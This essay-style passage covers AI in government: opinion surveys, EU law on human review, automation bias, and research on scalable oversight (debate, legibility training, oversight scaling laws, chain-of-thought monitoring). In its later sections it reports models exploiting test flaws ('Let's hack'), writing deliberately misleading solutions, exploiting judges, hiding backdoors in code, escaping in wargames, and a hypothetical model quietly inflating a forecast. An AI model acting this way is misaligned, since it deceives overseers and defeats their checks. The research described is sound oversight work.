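The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023 with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. But the assembly heard from no experts, and the system does not check facts,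 so a group that starts with a false belief can agree on it.

These results support using machines to help people negotiate, but people can value that help without wanting the outcome to become law. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth Global Dialogue, an international survey by a research organisation that studies public input into AI, 38 per cent wanted AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful. Only 13.5 per cent would make the common ground it found the basis for new policies or rules.

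### What people tell pollsters

*European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by Spain's IE University, is the best-known survey on replacing politicians. It polled 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021. Respondents were asked how they would feel about having fewer members in their national parliament and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would use their personal data to serve their interests as fully as possible. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, with support reaching 66 per cent in Spain but only about 31 per cent in Britain. Three quarters of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. Europeans aged 25 to 34 were especially supportive, and most over 55 were opposed.

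The university reported as a key finding that over half of Europeans supported "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms". That overstates the result, because someone who wants 50 fewer politicians in a chamber of 350 could also have answered yes. The question also assumed that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which is the main thing a sceptic would doubt. No parliament could maximise the interests of both a tenant and her landlord. Respondents could not answer "I don't know", although the survey allowed that answer to several other questions.

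Another reason to doubt the 51 per cent is that only about a third of the same Europeans would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their own welfare payments. People who trusted algorithms to make law would probably trust them with this much smaller decision too. Some may have wanted to punish politicians, since Europeans in the survey also chose ending corruption as the most important step to restore their belief in democracy.

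In IE University's survey two years earlier, one in four Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (*One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*). The questions in the two surveys were different, so support does not seem to have doubled between them.

Headlines have also exaggerated a more recent figure. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) quotes a Collective Intelligence Project report in which 58 per cent of people "trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". In a 2025 round with about 1,050 people, the project had asked separately how far they trusted their chatbot and elected officials to act in their best interests. According to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58 per cent trusted their chatbot and 28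 per cent trusted elected officials. These figures don't show that 58 per cent would choose the chatbot over the official. Only about 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.

The ninth round of the survey, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, is more useful because it measures confidence in AI separately from willingness to obey it. Again about 37 per cent agreed that AI could decide better than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them, while almost half chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

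The sample was not representative of any country. The project recruited people online, and two thirds were under 35. If anything, such a group would probably be unusually comfortable with AI, which makes its reluctance more notable.

For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI helping members of parliament (MPs) make better decisions, and about "AI or robots making decisions" instead of them. People in both countries preferred AI helping MPs to AI replacing them, and resistance to replacement was especially strong in Britain. In *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), the same researchers found that people were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less so when decisions were complex or left room for discretion.

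### From preference to consent

People can expect a machine to make better decisions than a politician without agreeing to be ruled by it. Similarly, a man may believe that his sister is better with money than he is and still refuse to let her control his bank account. He may want to make his own mistakes, or worry about what he could do if she was wrong.

Votes in an experiment come closer to consent than survey answers do, because they have consequences. But the players in the investment game voted for a rule that had finished training and that they had already tried. Citizens who handed power to a machine would be accepting decisions it had not yet made, on questions nobody had thought of when they voted. The players also risked little, since they could earn at most £8 in a game that lasted about half an hour. The researchers decided how many coins everyone received and when they voted,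 while a machine with real political power might influence both people's incomes and the next election.

The losing side also matters more in politics. In the closest of the three main contests, over 45 per cent of the votes went to the rival rule, and the people who cast them lost perhaps a few pence. If a similar majority approved an AI-designed pension system, the minority would have to live with it for decades, and their objections would need a hearing even if the vote had been fair.

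Surveys usually ask about an AI system without mentioning who owns it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people in the project's earlier survey rounds trusted chatbots but not the companies that produced them. A government that put a chatbot in charge would also be giving power to whoever could update it. People who accept the chatbot in a survey might object to giving its company that power.

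Approval could also mean less once a system helps to form public opinion. The virtual players in the investment game voted only according to what they were paid, so the system could win their votes only by changing the payments. An AI that both proposed a pension reform and mediated the public debate about it could also make the reform more popular by drawing attention to its benefits, and the result would show up in a later survey as public support.

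Hardly anyone has consented to a human government in detail either, so this standard may seem unfairly strict. Most people are born under a constitution they never approved and vote for parties whose manifestos they haven't read. But regular elections let them change their minds and replace the government with a rival party.

A town could let an AI system plan its bus routes for three years, keep enough human planners to take over again, and then hold a binding vote on whether to keep the system. The system would have no part in the campaign or the count. A yes vote would be much better evidence of consent than anything researchers have so far, though only of consent to AI planning of bus routes. If the town had dismissed its planners, residents might vote yes because nobody else could plan the routes.

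## The human reviewer that European law requires

Residents who vote to let an AI system plan their buses will probably still want someone at the town hall who can overrule a bad timetable. Lawmakers also tend to want a person in charge of automated decisions. The European Union requires this in two laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Albania's Constitutional Court also demanded human oversight when it ruled on Diella. These requirements assume that a human reviewer will notice and correct the machine's mistakes, but experiments give that assumption rather weak support.

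### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.

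Governments are most likely to rely on the last exception, and the regulation's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. Article 22 lists the rights to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision only for the other two exceptions. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

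That ruling came in the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what was behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

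The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's clients relied heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

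The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office that buys scores from a contractor and nearly always follows them, even if an official signs every letter. But the court did not say how often a client has to follow a score for the score to count as decisive. The judgment is also harder to apply to a score that only selects files for checking, as the Dutch tax authority's did, because an official then decides each case.

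A second case concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The judges ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

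The court suggested that it could help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is practical because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A benefits office can run a man's file again with one fact changed and tell him that he would have qualified if he had lived at his address for two years instead of one. If the office has the wrong date, he can correct it. If the date is right, he still doesn't know why having lived there for only a year counts against him, or whether it should.

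### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 mainly covers decisions in which no person takes part, while the AI Act describes what human overseers must be able to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, makers of "high-risk" systems must supply them in a form that people can effectively oversee. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must be free to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and they need a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

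Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a caseworker can know all about it and still have only four minutes for each file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points to an uneven division of responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the caseworker's employer decides how many files each person has to review.

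The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the fields where governments are most likely to use the technology.

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include certain systems in education, employment, policing, migration and the courts, as well as systems that assess whether someone is entitled to public benefits. Examples published by the European Commission show that a system can still be high-risk when a human is involved. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler takes over every flagged file, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension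 or refusal. The Dutch risk model fits that description well. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual claim is also high-risk.

In a less reassuring example, a system that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits can escape the high-risk rules because its work counts as a "narrow procedural task". It counts as one partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This is somewhat circular, since the system avoids the Act's human oversight requirements on the assumption that a human is already checking it. A case handler with forty files may read only the summary, and would then have no reason to look for a specialist's finding that it left out.

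The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention drafting legislation, advising ministers or scoring companies' bids for public contracts. Article 14 therefore does not require human oversight of a prime minister's chatbot, however much it influences him. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered the simple division used in Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to debts raised that way.

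The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. AI components of certain large EU databases have until the end of 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*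 (2026).

### How reviewers behave in experiments

A reviewer improves decisions only if she can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 benefit decisions and 30 of them are wrong. The reviewer reverses a third of the wrong decisions, which corrects ten. She also reverses 2 per cent of the 970 right ones, which adds about 19 new mistakes. The office ends up with about 39 wrong decisions instead of 30, even though she reversed less than 3 per cent of the system's decisions.

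Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), compared such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They tend to defer to bad advice, and when they override the system they often make the decision worse. He also argued that a promise of human oversight helps agencies introduce systems they could not otherwise defend. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before adopting a system, and then submit the plan to democratic review. This is a better rule than only requiring a reviewer, though an agency might find it hard to run a realistic test before the system is in use.

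Besides deferring too readily to an algorithm, reviewers may follow its advice when it fits their stereotypes and ignore it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and distinguish it from automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

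Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias, but people may still trust both too much. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment used civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials can learn to be careful, but these officials may have needed a national scandal to do so, and the effect could fade.

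Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or a fair one. They were about as likely to follow one as the other, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Bias is hard to spot partly because it is usually a pattern across many cases. A loan officer who sees one refusal at a time may find each plausible, while an auditor with a year's refusals in a spreadsheet could notice that most went to women.

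Newer studies suggest that advice from language models has similar effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked people to choose between job applicants, sometimes with simulated recommendations from a language model. People chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates without recommendations, but favoured whichever group the recommendations favoured. Qazi and colleagues (2025) found that deliberate errors in a language model's advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate, even though the doctors had trained in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Neither study tested officials whose decisions would affect real people, and an official who has to meet the claimant may take more care.

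### Blame without power

A reviewer who fails to catch an automated system's errors still changes who gets the blame. The person nearest to the system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose a caseworker approves 200 machine recommendations a day, and one of them wrongly stops a disabled man's benefit. An inquiry finds her name on the file. She had the right to reject the recommendation, so the agency can describe the case as human error and retrain her. But she didn't choose the software, set the daily target or decide which documents would appear on her screen. The managers who made those choices can truthfully say that a human made the final decision. Holding a named official responsible is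 a sound legal principle, but it works badly when that official has the least control.

### When a later government learns the rules

Even a well-run review system could become useful to people who want to abuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models mathematically how this might happen after a change of government.

An agency can't act on a language model's estimate that a decision is "probably" lawful. It needs thresholds, standard reasons and records so that it can treat similar cases alike and defend itself in court. Reviewers are also scarce. If they can examine 5,000 cases a year, they can check one in ten when the agency processes 50,000 but only one in a hundred when it processes 500,000, so the agency has to settle more of the doubtful cases by fixed criteria.

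The criteria create a stable boundary between actions that pass review and actions that get flagged. Peterson calls this boundary the "alignment surface", which does not refer to whether an AI system pursues its designers' goals. A new government inherits the boundary. Suppose ministers want to harass charities that criticise them. An order to inspect those charities by name would fail the review. But officials could draft a rule for choosing whom to inspect that covers most of them, such as charities with a recent rise in foreign donations, then read the objections and revise the draft until it passes. In an older bureaucracy, they would have to persuade many inspectors, any of whom might refuse or call a newspaper.

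In the model, the government can try M versions at each of N decision points. Each version has a probability p of being harmful and passing review, and a probability q of then staying in force long enough to matter. The chance that at least one harmful version passes review and stays in force that long is 1 − (1 − pq)ᴹᴺ. If p is 1 per cent, q is 50 per cent and M is 20, all invented values, the chance is about 10 per cent at one decision point and 63 per cent across ten. Reducing M to four would cut the chance across ten points to 18 per cent.

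Standardising the review makes openly illegal acts easier to detect, but it also makes each response more useful for planning the next attempt. The table shows how these effects could combine once a government with authoritarian aims is in power. The numbers are again invented, but they follow the model's equations.

| How far the agency has standardised its review | Open abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
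|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Halfway | 12.5% | 18% | 28% |
| Fully | 0% | 33% | 33% |

The first half of the reform is well worth having, but the second does more harm than good because there is little open abuse left to deter. Peterson also expects the danger to outlast its cause, because a government that expands automation in a budget crisis may leave behind a system that its successors find too expensive to dismantle fully.

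This is a theory without data, and its main result depends on the assumption that standard criteria help insiders more than they restrict them. Peterson acknowledges that the danger from further standardisation can disappear if clearer rules quickly enough remove the grey areas that a bad government would exploit. Officials have also long learned how to satisfy paper rulebooks, but he argues that generative AI is different because agencies can use it for so many kinds of work, and a trick that succeeds in one office may succeed in others. Researchers could test his prediction by checking whether, after a change of government, contested measures pass review more often in agencies with more standardised AI systems.

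He does not recommend keeping worse records, because outsiders need records to challenge decisions and because better records on their own reduce the risk in the model. He proposes limiting how many drafts an office can put through the review, separating the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, and giving courts and other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly.

### What a reviewer needs

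A reviewer needs enough time to find the kind of mistake she is supposed to catch. An official with 70 files and seven working hours has six minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm an address, but not to reconstruct a casual worker's earnings fortnight by fortnight.

She also needs information that doesn't come from the system. If she sees only a score and a summary, she can check whether they agree with each other but not whether they are true. She may need to see the claimant's payslips or call the employer. For some files, the agency could ask her to write down her own decision before she sees the machine's, so that the score cannot influence hers.

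She must be able to use her authority to refuse in practice. If agreeing takes one click but refusing takes a two-page memo and a manager's signature, most tired people will agree. Authority over single cases is also not enough when the rule itself is wrong, as income averaging was in Australia. A reviewer who keeps finding the same error should be able to have the system suspended while others investigate.

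Finally, reviewers have to find out when they were wrong. The agency should tell the person who approved the original decision when an appeal succeeds. But appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, because many people give up and those who wrongly receive money rarely complain, so the agency also needs to re-examine a random sample of approved files. If a reviewer overrules the machine in 1 per cent of cases, the machine may be excellent or she may hardly be reading the files. The agency can test her by slipping 50 files with known errors into a year's work. If she catches 15, it has good reason to think she is missing most other errors too.

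*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the stop button exists and that staff have attended a course on automation bias, but finding out whether they catch errors takes something like the planted files. An agency that bought the system to save on staff has little reason to run a test that might show it needs more of them, so a law or an outside auditor would probably have to require it.

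## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger AI systems

An agency can test a caseworker by planting errors in files because somebody there knows which files are wrong. That gets harder when an AI system's knowledge exceeds that of anyone who might check it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges, human or machine, supervise more capable systems. Researchers usually test these methods on questions whose answers they already know, such as mathematics problems, so the results are much clearer for mathematics than for politics.

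### When checking is easier than doing

A deputy head may need three weeks to fit 60 teachers and 900 pupils into 40 classrooms, but her assistant can check in an afternoon that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. The assistant can still catch a clash in a timetable written by a machine, even if neither she nor the deputy head could have produced one as good. But to confirm that no better timetable exists, she would have to search through the alternatives, which is at least as hard as writing a timetable.

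*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can show a machine how to label photographs. They can't show a robot how to do a backflip, but they can tell whether it has done one. In harder cases, the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to find unaided. A second machine could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and need criticising in turn.

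Checking a model's work can also be harder than doing the work. A model can produce a long draft in minutes, which is why reviewers of machine-written regulations fall behind. Even a short answer may rest on a calculation that no person has time to repeat.

### How debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed letting two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers could train the systems on the judge's verdicts.

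"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports or think of the objection, because each system has a reason to raise whatever helps its case.

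The exchange is short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering every beach and every temperature. If both sides choose their strongest points, its outcome is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go players is better by watching them play and counting the score.

The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as something to test, and it is probably true of only some subjects. In their small experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two competing systems chose them.

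### What the complexity result assumes

The 2018 proposal also included a mathematical result that replaces the human judge with a computer program. The program must finish in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time).

Working alone, the judge can settle only the questions it can answer within that time. If one system supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, like the timetable. With two systems it can go further. Let q be the question, x the first system's statement, y the second system's reply and H the judge's verdict. The first system wins if

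∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some statement x that the judge accepts whatever the reply y is. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe.

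Counting prime numbers shows how a limited judge can do this. Suppose a system states how many primes are below an enormous number. The judge can't count them, but it can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range and check that they add up. If the overall total is false, at least one of the halves must be false, and the opponent picks out a false one. They keep splitting the disputed range until they disagree about only one number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

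The result assumes optimal play, meaning that both sides always find the best statement available, however much computing that takes. No real system can do this, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the honest side might need an impossibly long computation to defend the truth. They designed debates in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of work, even if the dishonest side has vastly more computing power. This is an important improvement, but it is a theorem about formal procedures and doesn't show that a tired official will follow the argument.

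In 2020, researchers had human debaters argue mainly about counterintuitive physics questions and found that those defending a wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their honest opponents had no short way to rebut. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge which of fifty steps is wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests that judges give probabilities instead of verdicts. Debate could then remain useful as long as judges report low confidence when it hasn't helped them, though some questions would stay open.

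### Early tests with language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Debaters who had read the story each argued for one of two answers. They could quote passages, and a tool marked the quotations that really appeared in the text. The strongest debaters used GPT-4 Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others could question a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

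| Help the judge received | Language models as judges | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| A single adviser | 54% correct | 78% correct |
| A debate | 76% correct | 88% correct |

People who judged debates were nearly as accurate as people who had read the stories, and in earlier research those readers were right about 89 per cent of the time. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training chatbots to persuade voters tended to make the chatbots less truthful, which may be partly because they had no opponent and nobody was checking their quotations.

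The task suited debate, however, because the judges mainly lacked access to a text, and a debater could show them the decisive sentence. A finance minister's problem, by contrast, is often that she has the whole forecast but doesn't understand the statistics.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested more kinds of advantage that a debater can have over a judge. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each, covering areas such as mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three others, most of them weaker.

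Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all the tasks. Against the more demanding baseline of a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had read, although giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no benefit, and the weakest judge did better without it.

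Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. When the model advised alone, judges were equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones, which suits a government mainly worried about confident mistakes. But the study used no human judges, and all its models are now old.

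### Training a model to write checkable answers

A developer can also train the stronger system to show its work in a way a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check, whether or not it is how the model reached its answer.

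The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers, which gave it no incentive to write clearly. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually turned into largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right number. People had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They had done this reliably before the model was trained this way, but afterwards they became slower and less accurate.

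Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a much smaller checker, in one case a thousandth of its size. The model earned rewards for convincing the checker, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new checker on solutions from both roles. The checkers became harder to fool, and people became quicker and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training.

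The helpful model was as easy to check as the original and considerably better at mathematics, though not as good at it as the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of performance a legibility tax. A government might have to choose between the best available forecast and a slightly worse one that its auditors can check, and the second will often be the better choice.

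In the experiment, the model's deliberately wrong solutions also became harder for people to spot, although the researchers warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws. The training rewards depended on knowing the right answer to every problem, which is possible for schoolbook arithmetic but not for a forecast of next year's unemployment.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by solving the problem in its own way and writing the proof separately. This works in mathematics because each step of a proof can be checked on its own, even if the proof was written afterwards. In a ministry, it would bring back the problem of reasons written after the decision was made.

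### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the weaker side's rating is D points lower, its expected share of wins is

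1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points this is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. At 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

The researchers had language models play four games against one another. They then estimated how often nested oversight would let an overseer succeed against a system rated 400 points higher. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time will all succeed only 51 per cent of the time. The estimates below use the number of steps that works best for each game.

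| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Three of these figures are close to the 9 per cent from the formula, but this is partly a coincidence. The formula uses ratings for the game itself, while the table's 400-point gap is in general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. The same gap in general ability doesn't bring the same advantage in every game. If 100 points of general rating were worth only 50 in some game, a 400-point gap would shrink to 200 in that game, and the weaker side should win about 24 per cent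 of the time in a single step.

The 51.7 per cent success rate in debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Random players hardly ever win the other three games, so debate's higher rate does not show that it is safer. The ratings are more encouraging, because more capable judges did better at debate, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over them. In the coding game, more capable attackers improved faster than the guards, mainly because more of their harmful changes worked, not because the changes were better hidden.

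Engels and colleagues also show why even a good success rate may not be enough if failure is permanent. Suppose each round of oversight has a chance p of ending in permanent loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that affect them. The chance that humans are still in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10 per cent, this chance would fall below half by the seventh round, and if p were 1 per cent, by the 69th.

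These percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts for real institutions. The models had been told to play a part, many of the harmful code changes would have been obvious to a human programmer, and another model decided who had won the wargame. The study is most useful for its method, which regulators could repeat with current models and more realistic tasks. Regulators could also ask suppliers how large a gap in ability between overseer and AI system their oversight has been shown to work with, though few suppliers could answer.

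### New debate experiments in 2026

Researchers have more recently studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything the debaters can. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then judged the solution. Because the critic was free to agree, neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

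The critic made the judge substantially more accurate in three of the five pairs of models tested and had no effect in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them as testimony. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, for example, the judge can work through the program with that input. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critic may be enough, which would take much less computation than a long debate.

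Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for questions that a computer can't mark. Still, an agency could test for their two conditions before it buys a critic. It could give old cases with known outcomes to the critic and to its own reviewers, then see whether the critic does better and whether reviewers look up what it tells them.

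In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people who may start with false beliefs, as voters and ministers often do. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general view of the topic.

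Among people who read the debates, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is still only moderately better than a coin toss. A single adviser brought no improvement. When the researchers combined several people's judgments of the same debate in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related topic instead of the one debated. Their accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that the benefit carries over to related topics.

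Weaker language models benefited much less reliably. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall may have been due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority abandoned their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in panels of different judges. An agency that replaced a human review board with several copies of the same model could therefore lose correct minority opinions.

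*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with the cooperative procedure, but stronger judges did slightly worse. This may be because weaker judges find an agreed answer easier to follow, while stronger judges can learn something from the debate. If the two models agree on a mistake, they could mislead both kinds of judge.

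Most of these experiments asked models to debate without training them to win. Carro and colleagues review two 2026 studies that did train models through debate. In one, the training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored. In the other, models got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It therefore isn't clear that reading a debate would still help people if the debaters had been trained with people as judges.

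### Reading a model's chain of thought

In a debate, the judge assesses the arguments a system gives in its defence. A second automated system can also monitor a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The monitor flags anything suspicious so that people can block the action or examine it more closely.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. A language model of the usual design can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so on long problems it has to use the written text as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting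 a flaw in a test, or explaining that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

A finance ministry could learn things from a model's reasoning that the finished budget would not show. Suppose the reasoning includes the remark that growth of 1.8 per cent would break the deficit rule, so the model will assume 2.4 per cent. The published table would contain only the second figure, with some plausible reasons for it. An auditor who read the remark would know to check the growth assumption.

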